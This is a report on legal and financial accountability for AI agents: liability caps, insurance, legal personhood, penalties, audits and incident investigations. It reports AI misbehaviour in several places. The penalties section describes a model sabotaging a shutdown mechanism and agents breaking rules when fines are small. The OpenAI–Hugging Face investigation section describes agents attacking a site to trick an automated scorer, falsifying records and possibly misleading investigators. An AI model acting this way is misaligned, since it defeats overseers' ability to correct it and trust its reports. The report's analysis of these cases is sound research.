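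The vaccine tax is a flat levy that ignores a manufacturer's safety record. The second nuclear layer is also flat, because all large reactors would pay equally whichever one had the accident (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Private insurance can become flat too, because an insurer that cannot tell the two developers apart has to charge both $6 million. If cover is voluntary, the careful developer may then drop out and leave the insurer with the careless one.

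A liability cap distorts incentives differently. Suppose a developer's agents have a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident in a year and a 0.1% chance of causing a $20 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 million from the accident and $20 million from the catastrophe. If the law caps liability at $500 million, the developer's expected liability for the catastrophe is only $500,000, and victims or the public bear the other $19.5 million. A $5 million safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe would prevent $10 million of expected harm but save the developer only $250,000. The developer would save more, $500,000, by halving the chance of the smaller accident.

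If ten developers shared the remaining $19.5 billion equally through an industry pool, victims would be paid in full, but the safeguard would still save the developer only about $1.2 million. The other nine would together save about $8.8 million, so they would have good reason to insist on the safeguard if they could.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the leading AI developers it insures, that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. With so few members, though, each might treat the others leniently in the hope of receiving the same treatment.

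Abolishing the cap would do little about what Weil (2024, *The limits of liability*) calls uninsurable risks, where the harm could be too large for a court to enforce full damages. Governments have often acted as the insurer of last resort for such risks (Trout, 2024), but taxpayers then carry part of the cost.

OpenAI's standard business terms also generally cap what it owes a customer at the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to CSIS. This cap would not bind the hospital patient, who never agreed to it. But a small clinic that owed her millions could recover almost nothing from OpenAI, and might go bankrupt before paying her in full.

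### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most business insurance policies were written without AI in mind and neither include nor exclude it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. AIUC estimated in July that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it benefits if businesses worry about silent cover.

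Insurers have begun to address AI explicitly in their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The broadest excludes injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler 2026) also lists two narrower versions. One excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the other excludes injury and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

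More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to do so. But W.R. Berkley filed an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Because an allegation is enough under that wording, a victim who blames AI in her complaint could trigger the exclusion and lose the insurance money that would have compensated her.

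The exclusions are mostly precautionary so far. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad exclusions would cause confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Losses may be more common than claims. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had had AI-related losses (Douglas, *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*).

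Specialist insurers explicitly cover AI risks, but only for limited amounts. Armilla AI insures a customer for up to $25 million and AIUC for up to $50 million. Even OpenAI's cover for AI risks, reportedly up to $300 million, is far less than the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a single copyright case.

Some of these insurers ask for safety measures. AIUC insures only customers that pass its own standard for AI agents, with outside tests every quarter. Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance, and Beazley's underwriters require customers to answer questions about how they govern their AI. Insurers can therefore set conditions, but nobody has yet shown that these conditions reduce harm.

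### Insurers as private regulators

Once an insurer has sold a policy, it saves money on every accident it prevents. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes fire insurers that promoted brick buildings and car insurers that paid for crash ratings. American workplace injuries halved between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers liable for them, and Trout credits insurers' inspectors with much of the fall. Trout works for AIUC, and other changes at work, such as better machinery, probably helped too, but the mechanism is plausible.

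*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard if companies were taking too little care before they were insured and the insurer watches them closely. Trout thinks competition and the prospect of bankruptcy already make leading AI developers too careless. He would require them to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a mutual insurer, and would not let them use captive insurers.

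Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more pessimistic in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), largely because of what happened with cyber insurance. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and arguably financed ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. Insurers may know even less about AI. They have few past losses to study and, according to a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's of London market, often cannot tell whether a customer uses AI. Lyons adds that one faulty system can produce thousands of identical claims at once.

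Trout replies that nuclear insurers also started with almost no data. By the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which proved far closer to the actual rate than a government report's estimate of once in 20,000. AI systems are also much cheaper to test than reactors, and insurers could practise on hypothetical disasters. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* explains that the US Treasury already describes a hypothetical terrorist attack each year and asks insurers what it would cost them.

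A reactor changes little from year to year, whereas a developer may replace its model before an insurer has worked out how often the old one fails. Trout accepts that this is a real difficulty but argues that even crude premiums would help if they rose with the number of agents a developer runs. Such premiums would still give developers little reason to make each agent safer.

Insurers can also reduce their payouts without reducing harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This made the company less likely to fix the weakness. Trout proposes requiring more disclosure and allowing liability for catastrophes without proof of negligence.

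### Verdict

These arrangements serve compensation best. A no-fault fund could pay small, well-documented losses that nobody would sue over, while insurance and bonds make it more likely that a successful claimant is paid. All of them pay only up to a cap, and the cover available in 2026 is far too small for a catastrophe.

How insurance, compensation funds and required capital affect deterrence depends on who pays. Flat levies weaken deterrence. Risk-based premiums can restore it, but insurers cannot yet measure AI risk well enough to set them accurately. Bonds and required capital deter a company up to the amount it stands to lose.

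Insurance, compensation funds and required capital lead a company to correct a fault only if somebody makes correction a condition. An insurer can refuse to renew a policy until the company fixes the fault, and a few specialist insurers already set safety standards, but a fund or a bond can pay for the same fault repeatedly.

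## Legal personhood for AI agents

A few scholars would let an AI agent, rather than an insurer, compensation fund or bond trustee, hold the money for compensating victims, who could sue the agent for it. The agent would need legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights, duties or property and to sue or be sued. Companies already have it, which is why a passenger can sue an airline without naming its shareholders.

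People want legal personhood for AI agents for at least three reasons. Some want the agent to have its own assets or insurance to pay the people it harms. Some want to be able to sanction the agent by taking away something it values. Others think a sufficiently advanced AI system might deserve rights for its own sake. Only the first two are ways to hold AI accountable, and granting an AI rights for its own sake could make it harder to correct.

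*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can separate. A legislature could let an AI agent own property and make it liable for damages without giving it a vote, and without anyone settling whether it is conscious.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes fictional from non-fictional persons. Fictional persons, such as companies, exist because the law creates them, and the law can dissolve them. Non-fictional persons, such as human beings, have rights that the law recognises and mostly cannot withdraw. An AI agent would need only fictional personhood to hold its own funds.

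### A purse for victims

Roman law had a similar arrangement for people it treated as property. An enslaved person could not legally own anything, but an owner could let them trade with a separate fund, the *peculium*. Trading partners could sue the owner, but usually only for up to the value of the fund. The owner could generally first subtract from the fund whatever the enslaved person owed him, and the limit did not apply if he had authorised the deal.

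The cap applied only to contracts. When an enslaved person injured someone or damaged property, the owner had to pay the damages or hand the enslaved person over to the victim. The *peculium* is therefore a better precedent for an AI agent that fails to pay a supplier than for one that harms a stranger.

Leibo and colleagues propose a "digital peculium", which would require agents to hold registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might cause. They also borrow from maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts let claimants sue the ship itself, have it arrested in port and collect from its sale. A court could likewise seize an agent's working capital or "arrest" its software.

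Alexander and colleagues deny that these cases make the ship a person. In their view, the court takes control of property so that its ruling binds the owner, whoever that is. They cite *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), in which the court gave the casks no legal standing. If they are right, courts could seize an agent's assets, if it has any, without a new theory of personhood.

That condition matters more for software than for ships. A court can auction an arrested ship to compensate the victim, but a copy of an open-weight model would sell for nothing because every bidder can download it for free. The victim would therefore depend almost entirely on the agent's fund.

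Suppose an agent has $2 million, which its owner provided, and causes $10 million of harm.

| | Owner's liability limited to the fund | Owner fully liable |
|---|---|---|
| Victim receives if the owner can pay | $2 million | $10 million |
| Victim receives if the owner is penniless or missing | $2 million | $2 million |
| Solvent owner has at stake | $2 million | $10 million |

The fund helps the victim when the owner has no money or has disappeared. The cap on liability never helps the victim, who receives $8 million less because of it when the owner is rich.

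The cap also weakens deterrence. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of causing this harm in a year, and a $400,000 safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $500,000 of expected harm, so a fully liable owner would buy it. An owner with limited liability would save only $100,000 in expected damages and skip it. The fund would have to hold at least $8 million for the safeguard to be worth buying for that owner.

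Maritime law shows how low a liability cap can be. American law lets shipowners limit their liability for many accidents to the ship's value after the accident plus its earnings from the voyage, unless the owner knew of the fault. After the *Titanic* sank, its owner asked an American court to limit its liability to less than $100,000, against claims of about $16 million. The owner eventually settled for $664,000.

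The case for giving an AI agent its own compensation fund is strongest when nobody can find the agent's owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would not help once the sponsor had died or hidden behind an anonymous company. But people who hide their ownership are the least likely to pay into a fund. The paper therefore suggests making registration a condition of doing business, so that model providers and other agents would refuse to deal with an unregistered agent. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computers could avoid the model providers, but would find it harder to avoid every bank and customer.

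### Giving an agent something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein consider a future AI system whose goals conflict with people's. Current law would treat the system as property, so people could switch it off or retrain it whenever they liked. It would therefore have little to gain from restraint, and people who realised this would have a reason to act against it first.

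Salib and Goldstein modelled the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual attack is worth 1. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other stays peaceful, 1 instead of 0 if it attacks), so both attack and both end up with 1.

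They doubt that promising not to switch the AI off would solve this. People would gain little by keeping the promise, so the AI would have little reason to believe it. They would instead give AI systems private-law rights to own property, make contracts and sue. People and AI systems could then trade, and an attack would cost the attacker all future trade. If trade were worth $1 billion a year to the AI and a successful attack were worth $5 billion once, the AI would do better by keeping the peace as long as it expected more than five years of trade. (This ignores any preference for getting the money sooner.)

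If AI systems owned property, courts would also have something to take from them in a lawsuit. The threat of damages could then deter an AI system much as it deters a company.

The argument depends on how much people have to offer an AI. Even a vastly more capable AI could gain something from trading with people, but it might gain more by taking their land, energy and computers. Owning property would also make it richer and therefore better able to win a fight. The argument works best for systems that can take legal incentives into account when they plan but could not expect to win a fight.

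### Which agent did it?

A court has to know which agent is to blame before it can take that agent's property. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a homeowner who lets an AI agent speed up their internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-weight agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The cheap agents no longer exist, and the logs show that an agent nobody recognises approved the change.

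The paper separates two problems of identity. "Thin" identity links an AI's action to the person or company behind it, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into distinct agents with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the agent whose goals led to the harm.

Arbel and colleagues argue that holding people liable, for which thin identity would suffice, is not enough. They compare AI agents with employees. If a Walmart employee murders someone, the law may hold Walmart liable for careless hiring, but it also punishes the employee, who knew the plan and could easily have abandoned it. Someone who uses an AI agent is often in Walmart's position. They cannot predict what it will do next, and checking every step would defeat the purpose of delegating.

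The comparison between an AI agent and a Walmart employee leaves out that a developer can retrain a model, even if the results are unreliable, while Walmart cannot rewrite an employee's motives. Threatening the agent is therefore less necessary than threatening the employee.

Copying makes thick identity hard to establish. Suppose 100 copies of an agent share a goal, and each controls an account with $200,000. One copy can commit a fraud that brings in $1 million for the shared goal. Courts catch one such fraud in four and award $5 million in damages. If a court can reach only the guilty copy's account, the expected loss is $50,000 and the fraud is profitable. If the court can treat the 100 copies as one agent with $20 million, the expected loss rises to $1.25 million, which is more than the fraud brings in.

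But if the copies had separate goals, taking money from all of them would punish 99 agents for something they did not do and might not have been able to prevent. A court therefore needs to know how the agents' goals are related, which is hard to tell from their behaviour.

Arbel and colleagues try to avoid that question with the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. An A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The managing AI would hold a digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. The law would treat any action taken with a valid key or permission as the company's own, so the company could not blame a subordinate agent.

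The public register would establish thin identity by naming the human owners. Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. An AI that needs an A-corp's money and computing power for its goals has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly would lose their assets and fail, while better-run ones would survive.

This plausibly explains how companies come to act coherently, but it is less reassuring for victims, because an A-corp may fail because it owes damages it cannot pay. Its owners would normally have limited liability. Courts could make them pay more in some cases, such as when they had committed fraud or given the company too little money, and Arbel and colleagues are open to stricter rules if these prove too weak.

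### Whether penalties work on AI agents

A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent has a goal that lasts until the penalty arrives. The agent must also know about the penalty, expect it to happen and take it into account. The expected penalty must set the goal back by more than the harmful act would advance it, and the agent must not be able to escape the penalty by moving its assets or restarting as a new copy.

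Many current agents cannot be penalized effectively. An agent that exists only to book one gym class will have stopped running long before a court rules. If the developer resets or retrains the model in the meantime, the penalty falls on a system with different memories or goals. A copy of an agent could also continue its work without the penalty, which Leibo and colleagues compare to a "phoenix company" that carries on an old business without its debts. They suggest recording who created each agent and putting new agents from a penalized operator on probation.

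Some measures that look like penalties can work without deterring the agent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes negative rewards for agents that collude, restrictions on what they may do, and exclusion from the network where they trade. A negative reward during training corrects the model by changing how it behaves later. Exclusion stops an agent from colluding on that network again, even if the threat of exclusion did not deter it.

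The best experiment so far tested whether agents respond to fines on the company they work for. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked 12 language models to recommend a supplier of printer toner. An environmental regulation required a certified supplier, but the cheapest certified one charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

When the rule was worded as a command with no mention of a fine, ten of the models always obeyed it. When the wording added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, exactly what the company would save by breaking the rule, obedience fell from 100% to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4. Gemini returned to 100% when the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Five models obeyed every time despite the small fine. Each result comes from at most 25 runs, so small differences mean little,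 but the drops for Gemini and Gemma are far too large to be chance.

Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of Israeli daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. People can come to treat a small fine as a fee for breaking the rule, so a weak penalty for AI agents may be worse than none.

News of enforcement, by contrast, raised compliance. With a more softly worded rule and the small fine, the share of recommendations from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast that followed the rule rose from 8% to 92% when the model was told that another company had been fined. But under the same soft wording and small fine, compliance fell to 9% or less for every model when a user mentioned an urgent deadline. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever users asked brought only Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%, and three models still never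 followed the rule.

These results support fining companies more than granting AI agents personhood. Some agents already weigh a fine on their company when they make a recommendation, so a legislature can influence them without giving them property of their own. The experiment doesn't show how an agent would respond to a threat to its own assets.

There is less evidence on penalties aimed at the models themselves. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had models play a game in which each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. People usually put in less and less over ten rounds, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and Teo found that the models did not revise their expectations of the other players during the game. An agent that doesn't learn from earlier rounds may not learn from a penalty either. But these were small models from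 the 2024 Qwen 2.5 family, so more capable agents may respond differently. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes that agents limit their dealings with rule-breakers, acknowledges that nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct.

Some models may respond more strongly to being switched off. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told they would never run again. This could mean the threat of shutdown would deter them, though o3 may have been trying only to finish its task. Either way, shutdown is a poor penalty for a model that sabotages the mechanism needed to carry it out.

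### Punishing AI in criminal law

Damages take an agent's property, but a criminal conviction also condemns the agent. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch examined cases in which an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no person is clearly to blame. They argued that an AI's lack of a guilty mind does not necessarily rule out convicting it, because the law already convicts companies by attributing their employees' states of mind to them. Convicting an AI could express society's condemnation and give developers and users a reason to be careful.

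They still advised against punishing an AI, because doing so might require making it a legal person, which could lead to demands for further rights, and because modest extensions of civil and criminal liability for people would achieve most of the same benefits. The second reason seems right for any benefit that comes from deterring developers, since a court can deter them more directly by punishing them.

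Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor's *'Hard AI Crime': The Deterrence Turn* (2024) considers deterring the machine itself. An AI that chooses actions by weighing costs and benefits could in principle respond to criminal penalties if its designers made it count them as costs. But designers who can make an agent count penalties accurately may also be able to train it not to commit the crime, which would be simpler. Penalties would be most useful where designers cannot list the forbidden acts in advance and want the agent to follow the law as it changes.

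A conviction might also satisfy victims who want someone punished. Leibo and colleagues include this among the uses of sanctions, citing an argument that people have a psychological need for justice after harm. But victims may not feel that justice has been done if they learn that the convicted agent was one of 10,000 copies and that the rest are still working.

### A shield for companies

The most common objection is that companies would use AI persons to avoid paying. Air Canada tried a version of this when it argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If the tribunal had agreed, the passenger would have won a claim against a chatbot that was judgment-proof because it had no assets. Alexander and colleagues point out that AI companies can already create subsidiaries. Putting an agent into another legal entity would not by itself make anyone more accountable.

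Baeyaert (2025) argues in *Beyond Personhood* that developers who can blame a legally recognised AI have less reason to design and test it carefully. He would allow AI limited legal recognition in some settings but keep ultimate liability with people. Making the owner fully liable for whatever the agent's fund does not cover would meet this objection. It would also remove the owner's main reason to set up a fund voluntarily, so the law would have to require one.

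In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, partly because they thought this status would let manufacturers escape responsibility. By 2020 the Parliament had decided that AI systems did not need legal personality.

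The moral version of the objection is that treating an AI system as a person could obscure the responsibility of the people who built and used it. Giving the system its own fund does little to obscure that responsibility if the fund only supplements what the owner owes. The worry is more serious for criminal punishment, because the public might think that convicting the machine settles the matter.

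Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and inanimate objects, and Utah followed in 2024. A bill in Ohio, H.B. 469, would do the same and also stop AI systems from owning property or managing companies.

A ban on AI personhood may not stop an A-corp, because the legal person would be the company and its owners would be human. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2015 that existing company law may let software control a business. Lynn LoPucki warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such businesses would be most useful to criminals, and argued for banning them. The Ohio bill's limits on AI managers would block A-corps more effectively than the Idaho and Utah laws.

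### Recalling an agent that has rights

Suppose a hospital's AI booking agent starts deleting patients' appointments, and a regulator wants to withdraw it that night. If the agent is the hospital's property, the regulator needs authority only over the hospital or the developer, but an agent with legal personhood might have a right to object.

The conflict is manageable for fictional persons. Courts already dissolve companies and hold their owners liable, and an AI company or A-corp would have no stronger protection unless the law gave it some. But an A-corp that owned its servers could still keep a faulty model running after the developer had withdrawn it, so a regulator would need power over the A-corp as well.

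Giving an AI rights for its own sake would conflict much more deeply with correcting it. Alexander and colleagues tentatively favour non-fictional personhood for some future systems with human-like abilities, but not for the systems of 2025. For humans, this status brings rights to life and due process, freedom from slavery and freedom of conscience. If an AI had comparable rights, deleting it in a recall could violate its right to life, and retraining it to change its values could violate its freedom of conscience.

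Such rights need not make every recall unlawful. Governments can quarantine people with dangerous infections and hold the hearing afterwards. A regulator could similarly pause the booking agent, keep a copy and let someone argue its case later. But a pause only takes the agent out of use. If the fault lies in the agent's goals, a lasting repair may require a change that its rights forbid.

*Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and let an AI own its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computing power it needs to exist. These property rights would be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. As in Salib and Goldstein's argument, the aim is to make cooperation more attractive than conflict to a superintelligent AI. But courts could not then take the weights or computing power to compensate victims, or threaten to take them as a penalty. The developer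 would presumably also need the AI's consent to retrain it.

### Verdict

Legal personhood helps compensate victims only if the agent has money or insurance. A compulsory fund could pay victims when the owner is missing or insolvent, but it would leave many victims worse off if it also capped the liability of rich owners. Insurance or a bond in the owner's name can provide the same money without making the agent a legal person.

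The deterrent effect of personhood on AI agents is mostly unproven. Some agents respond to fines on their company, but no experiment has yet shown that an agent becomes more careful when threatened with the loss of its own property. Personhood would weaken deterrence for developers and owners if it let them pass liability to the agent.

Legal personhood does little to help correct an AI. A court could dissolve an AI-run company or exclude an agent from a market, but neither step repairs the model. Rights granted for the AI's own sake could prevent people from repairing it.

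## Audits and incident investigations

Lawsuits, fines and insurance premiums depend on someone outside a company knowing what its AI system did. One way to find out is an audit, in which someone other than the team responsible for a system or organisation examines it against a stated standard.

### What an audit needs and what it produces

An auditor needs access, a standard and evidence. Suppose an auditor examines the agent that took a tenant's rent twice. The software company provides access to the agent and its logs, and the standard is that the agent must never take more than the lease allows. The auditor runs the agent through 10,000 simulated rent collections, and it takes the rent twice in four of them. At that rate, an agent that collects rent from 50,000 tenants a month would charge about 20 of them twice.

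After the auditor reports that figure, the company still has to find the 20 tenants in its logs and either repay them or tell them so that they can claim. Someone also has to fix the agent. The company has a reason to be more careful next time only if a regulator, insurer, customer or court acts on the auditor's findings.

If they do act, the effect on deterrence can be large. The developer in the earlier example had a one-in-four chance of paying for a harm, and $4 million of safeguards made financial sense only if that chance was at least one in two. Audits would raise it to one in two if they led to payment in a third of the cases where developers now pay nothing.

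*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. The paper also warns that findings can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems.

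### New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Since July 2023, employers who use automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion have had to hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each rate by the highest. If a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

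American discrimination lawyers often treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating the law, though it might still lose a discrimination case. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city also largely lets auditors decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

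*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites and job listings of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, less than 5% in each case. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or weighs heavily in the decision. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posted nothing is exempt or ignoring the law.

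Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but employers with worse results had a good reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them, since a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a low ratio as evidence.

Even the published audits are of limited use. Consumer Reports, which helped run the study, concluded in *New Research* that job seekers could not be expected to find or use them. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected the 44 audit reports they could find by November 2024 and noted that even some of the auditors did not consider such audits full evaluations of the tools.

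The city did little to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, whereas state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right department. One caller to the hotline was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

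Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for a year. If the city notices one in 17 problems, a company under review can expect to pay at most about $32,000 for a year-long violation. The city chose the 32 companies it reviewed from published lists of employers that had posted audits, so a company that ignored the law and posted nothing could expect to pay less than one that complied at least partly.

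The city accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate those the state had identified. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because most of the test complaints never reached the department that gave it.

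### Investigations after an incident

A routine audit checks whether a company meets a standard, usually on a schedule, while an investigation starts with a known incident and works back to its causes. People who want such investigations for AI often point to aviation, where under international rules the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes charge of the wreckage after an air accident and can subpoena evidence. Lawyers cannot use the board's conclusions in a suit for damages, but they can use the facts its staff gathered. The board can recommend changes but cannot order them, and the Department of Transportation has to respond to its recommendations within 90 days.

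Airlines still face consequences, because the aviation regulator can fine them and passengers can sue them. On international flights, the Montreal Convention makes the airline liable, without proof of fault, for up to about $200,000 of a passenger's proven losses from death or injury. AI victims have no such guarantee, so if courts could not use an investigator's conclusions about an AI system, a victim might lose the only expert opinion she could afford on whether the developer had been careless.

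### Blame and disclosure

The case for keeping blame out of investigations is that people hide mistakes when admitting them is dangerous. Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment for reporting their own errors. In 2001 Denmark banned penalties for those who reported, except in serious cases such as gross negligence, and made it an offence not to report. In *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003), Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg wrote that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

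The reply is that disclosure without consequences gives a company little reason to prevent the next harm. If a developer could escape all liability by reporting, its $4 million safeguards would save it nothing in damages. Air traffic controllers gain little from letting two aircraft come too close, but a developer may earn a great deal by releasing a model early and may not suffer at all if the model harms strangers.

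Protecting employees therefore makes more sense than protecting companies. At OpenAI, for example, one team's early observations of the agents never fully reached the leaders who needed them. Engineers are more likely to raise an alarm if they know they will not lose their jobs for it, and the company can remain liable for what its agents do. Denmark's penalty for failing to report would also make sense for AI companies, because without it a developer that reports nothing would have an advantage over one that is honest.

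### The investigation at OpenAI

After the intrusion, OpenAI let two people from the evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigate how its agents had behaved. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also spoke to nine researchers.

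The investigators had unusually good access, but they could not run the research model behind most of the attack or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents described an obviously malicious act without making clear that it was malicious, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. About 7% of the records contained entries that the attacking agents had falsified, though the cases the investigators found were small tests.

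METR took no payment, but its team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and reported no important redactions beyond those described in the text. METR also admitted considering whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

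The agreed questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or OpenAI's planned fixes. They also left out how the agents had come to behave this way during training, which is probably what a developer most needs to know to prevent a repeat. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators in a fuller inquiry would need to search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changed.

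The investigation improved the account of what happened. The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, not to steal the answers to their test, as many people had assumed. This matters for correction because hiding the answers better would not have removed that motive. OpenAI gave the investigators much fuller data after they pointed out gaps, and wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that their assessment had informed its own analysis.

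It is harder to credit the investigation with any particular repair, because OpenAI had already announced improvements to its monitoring and isolation by the day both reports came out, and the investigators had not assessed them. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also omitted the exact instructions the company had given the agents. The investigation led to no known payment to Hugging Face.

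A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation conducted on such restrictive terms. For incidents above a set severity, the commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like the NTSB's, required by law if necessary. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the British government in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether its reporting requirements were adequate and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

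### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's next big assessment concerned a risk rather than an incident. If AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, developers may have less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour. METR kept a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR again took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models.

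They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders can check little of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is much better than silent redaction. But it said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

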